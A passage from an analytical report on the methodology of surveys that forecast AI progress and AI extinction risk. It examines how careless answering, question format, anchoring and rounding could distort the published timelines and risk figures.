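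The average may also hide a difference between the two versions of the question. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, which makes it easy to write probabilities that fall over time. The other half gave years, and would have had to put them in backwards order to make the same mistake. If nearly all the errors came from the first half, about 15% of that group made at least one.

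There were more impossible answers per person in 2023 than in 2022, which is a little surprising given how many more people finished. Chance would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty. The sort of person who quit in 2022 may have stayed until the end in 2023 and answered badly, in which case some of the gain in completion lowered the quality of the answers. The totals can't confirm this, and the 2023 survey also went to authors from a wider range of conferences.

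The 7.6% figure doesn't measure the careless share, because it includes honest misunderstandings and misses anyone who typed three arbitrary numbers that happened to rise. Many of the incomplete answers may also come from people who had a date in mind for a 50% chance but not for a 90% chance. Grace and colleagues removed the impossible answers before calculating their forecasts, so any damage to the published figures comes from careless answers that looked valid.

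Some respondents were clearly reading the questions. For each of eleven worrying scenarios, between 2 and 22 of roughly 1,345 respondents chose "I don't understand", although ticking a rating would have been just as quick. Of more than 2,600 answers to the extinction questions, only two were below 0 or above 100.

### Too many zeros and hundreds

A question about the causes of AI progress went less well. Grace and colleagues asked people to estimate how much less progress there would have been if only half as much of some input, such as funding, researchers' effort or better algorithms, had been available over the past decade. For every input, far more people than the organisers expected answered 0% or 100%.

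An answer of 100% for funding means halving the money would have wiped out a decade of AI progress, which almost nobody can believe. Grace and colleagues suspect that people misunderstood the question. Some may have rated the importance of funding from 0 to 100, for example. Low effort is another possibility, since telephone respondents in Roberts and colleagues' experiment chose the ends of numeric scales more often after answering many questions. Either way, the organisers kept these answers because 0 and 100 are valid numbers, so some bad answers got into the published results.

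Changes in the main forecasts suggest that many respondents answered with care. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT, the date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047, and the dates for 21 of 32 narrower tasks also moved earlier. People typing arbitrary numbers would not produce a shift like that. But the average forecasts could still have moved a long way even if a fifth of respondents had ignored the questions in both years.

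### Checks that nobody has published

The only figure Grace and colleagues give for time is their estimate of 16 minutes for the whole survey. They do not report how long people spent on each question, or whether anyone failed an attention check, which is a question that tests only whether the person read it. They also do not report how many people gave every item the same rating, or how answers changed between the start and end of the survey.

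Two sets of questions in the survey were well suited to checking for straightlining. In one, about 1,345 people rated how much concern each of the eleven scenarios deserved, from none to extreme. In the other, about 650 people judged how likely it was that AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits.

The published totals don't rule out a lot of straightlining, which here means giving all eleven scenarios the same rating. In the scenario ratings, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and each of the other scenarios got at least 30%. Anyone who straightlined must be among the 14% who rated false information lower than that, or among the 30% or more who had substantial or extreme concern about even the lowest-rated scenario. These figures alone would allow more than 40% of respondents to have straightlined. The real number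 is probably much lower, but finding it requires checking each person's answers.

Anyone could check the survey for low-effort answering, because the anonymised answers are public. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (Weinstein-Raun, 2024) introduces open-source code by Tom Adamczewski for analysing them. Counting the people who rated all eleven scenarios alike, or who gave the same three numbers for every milestone, would not take long. Testing for fatigue would be harder, because it would require knowing the order in which each person saw the four tasks, and that the order was random.

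The 2024 survey has not helped so far, because no figures for completion, skipping or impossible answers have been published. In October 2025 Grace described its results as "coming soon", and her post still had those words in June 2026. AI Impacts had no results on its blog in January 2026.

### The early and late extinction questions

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asks everyone about disaster twice, which might seem to offer a test of fatigue. On about the third page, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist and say how good or bad its long-run impact will be. In 2023, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcome. At the end of the survey, each respondent got one of three questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Between 41% and 51% gave this at least a 10% chance,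 depending on the question.

The wording changed as well as the position, so this rise should not be put down to tiredness. On the early question, people had to divide 100% between five kinds of outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad, which leaves less for any one of them. On the late question, they gave a single probability. The late question also explicitly covered permanent disempowerment, and did not include the instruction to assume that HLMI would exist. Some of these changes should raise the answer and others should lower it.

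It isn't clear whether fatigue would raise or lower estimates. A tired respondent might round 7% up to 10%, put 0%, or repeat an earlier answer. Grace and colleagues point out that the early question had a median of 5% and the late ones had medians of 5%, 10% and 5%. This consistency is weak evidence of care, because people who remembered and reused their first number would give similar answers, as would careful people with stable views.

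To measure fatigue, the organisers would need to randomise the position of an identically worded question, as researchers did in the experiments on the general public. The organisers instead varied the wording, which is useful for seeing how much wording matters but can't also measure fatigue.

### People who decline

Some critics worry more about the researchers who never took the survey. This problem is separate from fatigue, because an unrepresentative group can still answer carefully. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built. If others like him also declined, the published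 risk figures are too high.

Grace accepts that some people decline because of their opinions, but thinks they are few. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known about the extinction questions before opening the survey, and only about 15% of those who opened it left without answering anything. In 2024 the organisers asked people who declined to explain why. Two of the twelve who replied mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, but twelve people out of tens of thousands are far too few to settle the matter.

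The bias could also run in other directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys like this may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her invitation, suspects that they attract junior people with less email to answer. There is some support for this, as authors with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. However, Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to opinions about extremely bad outcomes.

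Dietterich also told Scientific American that he didn't think most of those who do answer were "performing a careful risk analysis". According to the magazine, nobody asks them to back up their predictions. If a careful risk analysis means working through how a catastrophe might happen and how likely each step is, he is surely right, because nobody can do that in part of a sixteen-minute survey. Grace does not claim that respondents do this. She describes the forecasts as rough estimates and thinks people should respond to them with more dedicated analysis rather than act on the exact numbers.

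## The case that question form matters more than tiredness

Researchers who took ESPAI in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within either 17 or 34 years, depending on which question format they received. Tired or careless respondents can't explain the difference, because the formats were assigned at random and each group should have contained about as many of them. Results like this support a third view of expert surveys, that anchors, formats and wording change the answers far more than questionnaire length does.

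### Giving years or giving probabilities

Both formats collect the same information, so someone with a settled belief would describe the same curve in either one. Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. In the fixed-probabilities format, the form supplies 10%, 50% and 90%, and she writes 5, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-years format, the form supplies 10, 20 and 50 years, and she writes perhaps 25%, 50% and 90%.

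The 17-year estimate came from researchers who filled in years, and the 34-year estimate came from those who filled in probabilities. Grace and colleagues report that the second format, called fixed-years, also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The published date of 2047 therefore combines answers to both question formats. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves from both formats, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. The fixed-probabilities answers alone would have given about 2040, and the fixed-years answers alone about 2057. That 17-year gap is larger than the change in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023, when it moved 13 years earlier.

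Comparisons over time are more reliable, because the organisers used the same two formats in both years. Even the longer of the 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. So ESPAI is better evidence that researchers' expectations changed than of any particular date.

Nobody has measured the effect of tiredness in AI experts, so it is hard to compare with the effect of question form. The telephone experiment by Roberts and colleagues found that 55 extra questions hardly changed how the public used rating scales, but a shift in ratings can't be converted into years. The evidence that question form matters is stronger because it includes a randomised comparison among AI experts, which found a large effect in the same direction each time. There is no similar evidence on how fatigue affects AI forecasts.

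### The gap between tasks and occupations

The same survey contains an even larger discrepancy. Grace and colleagues put full automation of labour (FAOL) at 2116, which is 69 years after HLMI. Yet machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job, so the two milestones should arrive at about the same time. The gap has appeared in every edition with published results:

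| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. No respondent was asked both, so none had to reconcile the two forecast dates.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. Respondents may anchor on their own earlier answers. Before the FAOL question, they give dates for four occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then for one that they expect to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just written 60 years for her last occupation can't sensibly write 40 for all of them, and she may add a few decades in case she hasn't thought of a job that is harder to automate.

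Anchoring usually means being pulled by an irrelevant number, but a date for the hardest job is highly relevant to the date for every job. The run of questions may help, because it makes people think about a specific difficult occupation, which the HLMI question does not. On that reading, 2116 is the better-considered forecast, and 2047 is what people say when nobody has reminded them of the hard cases.

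The two questions may also mean different things to people. "Every task" may suggest short, self-contained pieces of work like those in the rest of the survey, while "every occupation" suggests whole careers, with responsibilities and dealings with other people. Grace and colleagues told respondents in both groups to think about feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work for which being human is an intrinsic advantage. Some respondents may have found that hard when imagining the end of all jobs.

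The instructions also differed, because only the HLMI group had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group may therefore have allowed for wars and other disasters, which could explain part of the gap but probably not most of it. Suppose respondents would have given FAOL an 80% chance by 2116 if nothing went wrong. To lower that to 50%, they would have to see a 37.5% chance of a disaster that halts progress through 2116, since 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5. Few researchers are likely to put the risk from causes other than AI that high.

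Fatigue seems the least likely explanation. FAOL comes at the end of a run of similar questions, but a respondent in a hurry would be more likely to repeat an earlier date than to give one several decades later.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own research area had come since they started working in it. An area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another twenty at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than to the 93 for full automation of labor (FAOL). But this method assumes constant speed and covers one research area at a time. Like the HLMI question, it doesn't direct respondents to consider occupations such as surgery or retail.

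Random assignment could separate these explanations, if the organisers changed one feature at a time:

| Change to the survey | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Ask about FAOL before the single occupations | Respondents' earlier answers |
| Write "tasks" instead of "occupations" in the FAOL question and leave the rest alone | Different meanings |
| Tell the FAOL group to assume no major disruption | Different instructions |

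Crossing all three changes would give eight versions of the question. The 2,488 people who answered about HLMI or FAOL in 2023 would have been enough for 311 per version. It would also be useful to add a version in which respondents read the list of occupations but don't give dates for them. If their FAOL forecasts are still late, the list delays forecasts by reminding people of difficult jobs. If the forecasts are early, the delay comes from respondents giving their own dates for the occupations.

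### Odds of one in X

The largest known effect of question form in this field was found in surveys of the general public. In their 2023 report on the XPT, Karger and colleagues asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5%, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first read ten examples of other probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

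The first of these answers is 750,000 times smaller than 5%, and the second is 600,000 times smaller than 2%. Few people can have changed their beliefs about the end of the world by that much because of a sentence about lightning. More likely, most of them had no numerical belief to report and formed one from whatever was on the page. Asking for a percentage encourages whole numbers between 1 and 99, while asking for odds next to examples in the millions encourages answers in the millions.

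Karger and colleagues changed the format and the examples together, so the result doesn't show which mattered. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed testing them separately. Some people would see the rare events written as percentages (0.0003% for lightning), while others would see odds with only everyday examples, such as 1 in 6 for the roll of a die. If estimates fall sharply only when the examples are rare events, the examples are acting as anchors or showing people how small a probability can be. If estimates also fall sharply with everyday examples, the format itself is responsible.

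No published experiment seems to have tried this on AI experts. One of the institute's employees commented that the tournament's participants were probably less affected than the public, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are fluent in probabilities. Another commenter replied that "less affected" may not be very reassuring when the effect is six orders of magnitude. If the effect on experts were a hundred times smaller than on the public, it would still cut a 3% risk by a factor of several thousand. The employee's argument also applies less to ESPAI, where few respondents had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive.

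Grace doubts that this is a big problem for her survey. She argues that someone with a minuscule probability in mind would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and she asks what those answers would mean if 5% stood for something tiny. It would be strange if they were all confused in the same way. She also notes that the effect has been seen only once, and that nobody knows whether the lower answers are more reliable. Finally, people who think a lot about AI have presumably come across other low-probability events, so if such comparisons lowered estimates, their answers should be lower than other people's, but they are similar or somewhat higher.

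The higher answers are a good argument against the idea that respondents mean one number and write another. The argument is weaker if they had no number in mind, because then the percentage format produced all of the answers, whether 5%, 10% or 50%. The comparison with people who have thought more is only suggestive, since worry may have made them think about it. But she is right that nobody should replace the experts' 5% with one in 15 million. Ezra Karger, who led the XPT research, said in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *#200* (2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

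### Round numbers

Someone who thinks the risk is "small but not negligible" is more likely to write 5% than 4% or 6%. Someone who thinks it is a bit bigger writes 10%, and 50% can mean either an even chance or "no idea". Careful respondents round too, and a rounded answer is often more honest than 7.3%, but rounding affects what a median can show.

The three versions of ESPAI's final extinction question, for example, had medians of 5%, 10% and 5%. The 10% came from the version about human inability to control AI. That version describes only one of the ways AI could cause the disaster, so its probability can't be higher than that of the general version, yet its median was twice as high.

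Wording explains part of this, since a vivid cause can make an outcome seem likelier. Rounding then magnifies the difference. In every version, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance was fairly close to half. If few people write 6, 7, 8 or 9, the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of the group reaches 10%. A modest difference between groups can therefore double the published median, while a larger one may not change it if both groups' shares are on the same side of half.

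Rounding also makes medians look steadier than they are. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested this as a reason for the narrow confidence intervals around the XPT medians. When many people write the same number, resampling the group usually gives that number as the median again. Rounding also helps explain why Grace's median stayed at 5% when she allowed for the least worried people being missing from the data, because the people at the 45th and 50th percentiles had written the same number. Her conclusion about drop-out is still correct, but a median that stays at 5% under every adjustment doesn't show that the researchers surveyed could tell 5% from 3%.

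### A baseline that turned out to be wrong

In one of LEAP's first surveys, Murphy and colleagues accidentally gave respondents an anchor. They asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist by 2030, and showed a baseline of 2% from an early version of an economics paper. A later version of that paper estimated 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The median expert had forecast 18%, and the median member of the public 10%.

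What experts would have said with the right baseline depends on how they used the wrong one:

| How respondents used the 2% | Forecast from 2% | Forecast from 4.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied it by nine | 18% | 37% |
| Added 16 points to it | 18% | 20% |
| Ignored it | 18% | 18% |

Murphy and colleagues describe the 18% as roughly four times the current level, which is correct for the revised baseline. But the experts saw a lower baseline, which made 18% a ninefold rise. The same problem affects the experts' more cautious forecasts. Their median 25th-percentile forecast was 9%, which is four and a half times the baseline they saw but only a little over twice the revised one.

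Since everyone saw 2%, there is no comparison group, and the size of the effect is unknown. Showing half the panel 2% and the other half 4.1% would have measured it. The case is still instructive because a conscientious respondent ought to use a baseline. An expert who extrapolated carefully from this one would have carried its error into her forecast, while someone who skimmed past it and wrote down a hunch would have avoided it.

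### The dispute over slow, moderate and rapid progress

Another LEAP question caused a public argument soon after the results came out. Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for AI in 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. They asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. They reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

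Yarrow Bouchard objected to this in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). A forecast of how many people will vote for something is not the probability that it will happen. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 95% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her best estimate of the vote share is

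0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.23

so she answers 23%, although she thinks the chance is 10%. Other assumptions would put her answer below her real probability. One can't work back from the vote share to the belief without knowing what she expects of the panel.

One of the LEAP report's authors explained that the question asks how the panel will vote in 2030 because nobody can settle objectively whether progress was "rapid", and a vote lets the organisers reward accurate forecasts. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now gives the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The correction doesn't fix the answers, since nobody knows which question respondents thought they were answering. One participating forecaster admitted misreading the question and took this as decent evidence that it was too confusing to be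 useful.

Bouchard also complained about anchoring. In the slow scenario, AI can already handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. No option describes less progress. Bouchard thought this scenario was close to artificial general intelligence, and worried that calling it "slow" would make people treat it as the least that could happen. The LEAP author replied that the phrase "best matching" covers worlds that fall short of the slow scenario, and that some people thought that scenario had already arrived.

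A commenter who had recommended a grant to the institute argued that the answers show little sign of a problem, because experts gave the slow scenario only 28%. Bouchard seems right to reply that if experts had given it 95%, someone could have said they had seen through the framing, so no result could count as evidence of bias. Measuring how much the scenarios shaped the answers would require showing a second version of the question to a random part of the panel. The author says LEAP contains some tests of framing, with results to follow.

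The author defends the question partly on grounds of length. The team had tried versions that described current capabilities, and knew that more scenarios would cover more possibilities, but both would have added to the burden on respondents, which also lowers the quality of answers. Concerns about question form and fatigue can therefore lead a survey designer to opposite choices, because the clearer question is often the longer one. Someone who thinks form matters most should be willing to tire respondents a little to get a clearer question.

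### Whether more effort would help

Proponents of the fatigue view can reply to most of this evidence that people may rely on the format because they are not trying very hard. Krosnick's theory predicts something like this, since a respondent who wants to save effort will take cues from the page. If so, the gap between 17 and 34 years is a symptom of satisficing, and people with more time or motivation would give the same date in either format.

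The best test of whether motivation removes anchoring is *Cognitive Biases* (2023), in which Enke, Gneezy and colleagues ran experiments with 1,236 students in Nairobi and randomised how much they could earn in the final part. For the anchoring questions, each student first typed a number that obviously had nothing to do with the answer. Students whose phone number ended in 4 or lower typed the first two digits of their birth year (19 or 20), and the others typed 100 minus those digits (81 or 80). The computer then asked, for example, whether light takes more or less than that many minutes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and how many minutes it takes.

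Some students could earn $1.30 for a correct answer and others $130, which was more than the typical participant's monthly income. The larger prize made students spend 24% longer on each anchoring question but did not measurably reduce the anchor's effect. With the small prize, each extra point on the anchor raised the average answer by 0.49 points, so students who started from 80 gave answers about 29 points higher, on average, than those who started from 20. With the large prize, the effect was 0.017 points larger, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

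With a standard error of 0.08, the anchor's true pull under high stakes could have been as low as about 0.35, a reduction of more than a quarter. The 24% increase in response time was also only 24 seconds. Enke and colleagues have therefore shown that offering a month's income doesn't eliminate anchoring, but not that hours of research would fail too. An expert at home can look up the share of work hours that AI assists, an option that students in a laboratory don't have when asked the distance to Jupiter.

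Higher stakes did help with questions where an obvious but wrong answer comes to mind, raising the share of correct answers by about 10 percentage points. Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps people override a gut reaction, but does less when they don't know how to approach the problem. Forecasting HLMI looks more like a problem people don't know how to approach. Enke and colleagues also asked 68 researchers and students familiar with experimental economics to predict the results, and on average they expected much larger gains from incentives than the experiments showed. Survey organisers who hope that better pay will remove bias may be overestimating incentives in the same way.

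The source of the anchor seems to matter. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich distinguished anchors that an experimenter supplies from anchors that people come up with themselves. For example, many Americans asked when George Washington became president start from 1776, know that this is too early, and count forwards. In *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005), they found that payment for accuracy and warnings about bias made people move further from their own anchors, but not from supplied ones. From later experiments, they concluded that people usually stop adjusting at the first plausible value unless they are able and willing to keep looking, which is very close to weak satisficing.

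Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson (2010) found in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* that incentives can reduce the pull of supplied anchors too, provided people are sure which direction to adjust. AI experts will often lack that certainty. A respondent looking at a printed "20 years" may not know whether the right date is earlier or later.

These findings suggest a possible explanation for the gap between ESPAI's two formats. Respondents asked for a year may count forwards from today and stop at the first date that seems plausible, which would make their dates too early. Respondents asked for a probability may count up from zero and stop at the first plausible percentage, which would make their probabilities too low and the implied dates too late. Together, these errors would produce a gap in the direction that Grace and colleagues found. If respondents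 do set their own anchors in this way, more effort should narrow the gap. But this is speculation, and the cause could be something that effort doesn't affect.

The public ESPAI data would allow a rough check. If the two formats give closer dates among people who had thought a lot about the timing of HLMI than among people who had not, that would favour the effort explanation. This would not be proof, because having thought about a topic before is different from trying hard during the survey.

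Expertise does not seem to protect much against supplied anchors. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German legal professionals read about a shoplifter and roll a pair of dice loaded to total either 3 or 9. Those who rolled 3 recommended sentences of about five months on average, and those who rolled 9 about eight. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale let estate agents tour a house and gave different agents different listing prices for it. The agents' valuations followed the listing price, though few of them named it as one of their main considerations. The dice are the cleaner test, because a listing price carries some information about what a house is worth. Neither group was forecasting technology, but both had trained for the kind of question they were answering, unlike an AI researcher asked to predict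 when surgery will end as a profession.

If respondents make more effort but anchoring persists, their answers will be less scattered around the same distorted centre, and the forecasts will look more trustworthy without being more accurate. A larger sample has the same effect. ESPAI had almost four times as many respondents in 2023 as in 2022, which narrowed the confidence interval around the HLMI forecast but could not reduce the gap between the question formats. Shorter questionnaires and better pay would not reduce that part of the error either. Organisers would have to vary the numbers and wording that respondents see, publish the result for each version, and treat the spread as part of the uncertainty. For HLMI in 2023, that would mean reporting the 50% dates from the two formats, 2040 and 2057, alongside the combined figure of 2047.

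## How far careless answers could move the AI figures

Nobody has measured what share of ESPAI's answers are careless. The calculations below, which are this report's own, show how large that share would have to be to change the published results. They use mainly the 2023 figures that Grace and colleagues published.

If ε is the careless share, the organisers see a mixture:

observed answers = (1 − ε) × true distribution + ε × careless answers

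If ε is 10%, then 90% of the answers reflect what respondents believe and the other 10% could be anything. We assume for now that careless respondents hold much the same beliefs as everyone else but didn't report them.

### Medians

Imagine 1,000 answers sorted from lowest to highest, 100 of them careless. The true median is the middle of the 900 careful answers. If all the careless answers are at the top of the list, the careful ones fill places 1 to 900 and their middle is at about place 450. If the careless answers are all at the bottom, the careful ones fill places 101 to 1,000 and their middle is at about place 550. Any other arrangement puts it somewhere in between, so the true median lies between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the observed answers. For any careless share,

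observed quantile (1 − ε)/2 ≤ true median ≤ observed quantile (1 + ε)/2

Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, proved a general version of this result for all quantiles and showed that narrowing the range requires knowing more about the errors. It makes no difference how extreme the careless answers are, since someone who types 100% moves a median of 5% no further than someone who types 11%.

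The best question for testing the effect of careless answers is the early one in which respondents divided 100% between five long-run outcomes of HLMI. Nobody could skip it, so anyone who didn't want to think about it had to make up numbers. Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance and 38% gave it at least 10%. The published median is 5%.

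In the survey, 42.2% of answers were below 5% and 62% were below 10%. If ε is the share of careless answers, the true median can be below 5% only if (1 − ε)/2 is less than 0.422, which requires ε to be more than about 16%. The true median can reach 10% only if (1 + ε)/2 is at least 0.62, which requires ε to be at least 24%.

Both thresholds assume that all the careless answers shift the median in the same direction. If 16% of respondents were careless, the true median could be below 5% only if every one of them wrote 5% or more. If only three-quarters of them did, more than 31% of respondents would have to be careless. If half or fewer did, no number of careless answers could have raised the median from below 5% to 5%.

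Horowitz and Manski quote a textbook on robust statistics as saying that gross errors usually affect 1% to 10% of routine data, and the SIOP guide suggested that 5% to 15% of survey responses may show notable low effort. Neither range comes from surveys of experts, and ESPAI's impossible answers (3.1% of milestone answers, from 7.5% of people) don't measure the careless share either. Still, all these figures are below the 16% threshold, so the finding that the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome looks fairly safe. With about 2,700 answers, the 57.8% has a margin of error of about two points, so the real threshold could be from 12% to 19%.

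The result is less secure if careless respondents hold different beliefs from careful ones. A researcher who finds the question silly, for example, may be both less worried and less careful than her colleagues. In that case the careful answers no longer represent everyone, and Horowitz and Manski's range widens to the observed quantiles ½ − ε and ½ + ε. The true median could then be below 5% with a careless share of only 8%, and could reach 10% with a share of 12%. But the first case requires every careless respondent to believe the chance is below 5% and still write 5% or more. Someone who thinks the question is silly seems more likely to write 0.

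Far fewer careless answers would be enough to change some of the medians for the three extinction questions at the end of the survey. The table below is again based on the assumption that careless respondents have typical beliefs.

| Question | Gave at least 10% | Published median | Careless share that could move the median across 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome of HLMI | 38% | 5% | 24% |
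| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 47% | 5% | 6% |
| The same within 100 years | 41% | 5% | 18% |
| The same through human inability to control AI | 51% | 10% | 2% |

A careless share of just over 2% could account for the 10% median on the question about inability to control AI, so the difference between 5% and 10% in these results deserves little weight.

Subgroup medians can be just as sensitive to careless answers. Among people who had worked in their current field for at least ten years, 51.4% put the probability of the extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and careless answers from 3% of the group could be enough to move its median below 5%. Among those with at least twenty years, only 48% answered 5% or more, so their median is already below 5%.

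### Means

With a mean, it matters a great deal what the careless people wrote:

true mean = (observed mean − ε × careless mean) / (1 − ε)

The observed mean for the extremely bad outcome was 9%. Suppose again that a tenth of respondents were careless.

| What careless people wrote for "extremely bad" | True mean |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% |
| 20%, from spreading 100% evenly over the five boxes | 7.8% |
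| 50% | 4.4% |

A bored respondent who still wanted a neat answer would probably enter an even spread, which would have inflated the published mean by a little over a percentage point. If careless respondents instead wrote 50%, the true mean would be less than half the published one, while the true median would still be at least 5%.

The last row is close to the worst case that the published figures allow. If a tenth of all respondents answered 50%, they would contribute 5 of the 9 points. The other 28% who answered at least 10% would contribute at least 2.8 points, and the 19.8% who answered between 5% and 10% would contribute at least 1. These add up to at least 8.8 points, so hardly anyone else could have answered more than 10%, which is hard to believe because ESPAI respondents disagreed about almost everything.

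Horowitz and Manski give a general version of this limit. Deleting the highest tenth of the observed answers gives the lowest possible true mean, and deleting the lowest tenth gives the highest. Based on the published shares, the true mean is between about 4.2% and 10%. Anyone with the public data could calculate the exact range.

### Timelines

ESPAI's headline dates behave more like means than medians, because they come from an average of everyone's curves. That average reached 50% in 2047.

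If a tenth of the curves came from careless answers, the chance of HLMI by 2047 on those curves could be anything from 0% to 100%. The average for the remaining curves would then be between (50 − 10)/0.9 and 50/0.9, or between 44% and 56%.

To turn this into years, we need the dates when the published curve passes 45% and 55%, because the true 50% date must lie between them. The curve passes 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. A straight line between those two points rises two percentage points a year, which would put 45% about two and a half years before 2047. But the real curve seems to flatten as it rises, so a better guess is roughly three years, and it could be more.

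The flattening matters much more on the late side. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reports that the same curve reaches 80% only in 2110. Between 2047 and 2110, the chance therefore rises by an average of less than half a percentage point a year, and a straight line would reach 55% more than ten years after 2047. The curve is probably steeper than that just after 2047, so ten years is likely to be too many. This estimate is rough and depends most on the slope near 2047.

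In the half of the survey that asked for years, a careless respondent might type 5, 10 and 20, which implies that HLMI will almost certainly have arrived by 2047. Such answers make the published date too early. In the other half, the form supplied 10, 20 and 40 years for this question, and a careless respondent might type 10%, 50% and 90%. Those answers imply a chance of about 60% by 2047, which is close enough to the average to change it little. If a tenth of respondents were careless and divided evenly between these two habits, the chance by 2047 without their answers would be about 47% instead of 50%.

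If a tenth of answers were careless, the true date could be anywhere from about 2044 to about 2057. That range is a worst case, because it requires all the careless curves to lean one way. The two question formats produced an actual difference of similar size, with dates 17 years apart. Moving the combined date from 2047 to 2040, the earlier of the two formats' dates, would require around a quarter of answers to be careless and all of those to lean late.

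### How the organisers combine the answers

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much the published dates depend on choices made after the survey closed. Some of these choices mattered very little. The smooth curve that Grace and colleagues used can't pass through all three of a person's points, and it fits the answers of more than 15% of people extremely badly. Replacing it with a curve that passes through every point hardly changed the combined forecast.

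Adamczewski made other choices that mattered a lot, such as treating HLMI and FAOL as two ways of asking the same question, pooling the answers with equal weight, and taking the median of people's probabilities for each year instead of the mean.

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
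| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled 50% date is 26 years later than the one most people quote. Most of the difference comes from pooling, since Adamczewski's method gives 50% dates close to the published ones when applied to each question separately. Switching from the mean to the median mainly narrows the forecast, making the dates for low probabilities later and those for high probabilities earlier.

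Careless answers help show why the mean gives a date like 2843. If a tenth of people write "never" or some enormous number, their curves stay near zero for centuries. The average can then reach 80% only when the other nine-tenths average 89%. Some respondents surely are sincere sceptics, and their answers have the same effect.

Averaging the dates themselves would not give a useful figure. Among people who gave years for FAOL, the median answer for a 50% chance was 70 years and the mean was 784,000 years. Since "never" counted as 100 million years, about three such answers among nearly 400 people would produce that mean.

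Some forecasters recommend the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme predictions more weight. Adamczewski's example is a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10%, whose ordinary mean is 5.5% and whose geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the 1% becomes 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. That drop makes sense if the person meant 0.1%, but if they typed it just to get to the next page, a careless answer has far more influence than it deserves. A single 0% takes the whole forecast to zero. So many ESPAI respondents' curves reach 0 or 1 that Adamczewski couldn't use the method without first replacing the extreme values.

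Of these methods, the median is the least vulnerable to careless answers, but they can still move it a lot. Adamczewski found that answers on the chance of FAOL by 2080 or 2100 formed one big cluster near 0% and another near 100%. When the clusters are similar in size and few answers fall between them, a small share of careless answers can move the median most of the way from one cluster to the other. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement overall, and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years.

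Readers also choose which figure to pass on. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of them gave only the HLMI date. The 50% date for HLMI is more than 60 years earlier than the one for FAOL, a gap several times as large as the biggest shift that would result if a tenth of answers were careless.

### Rare events

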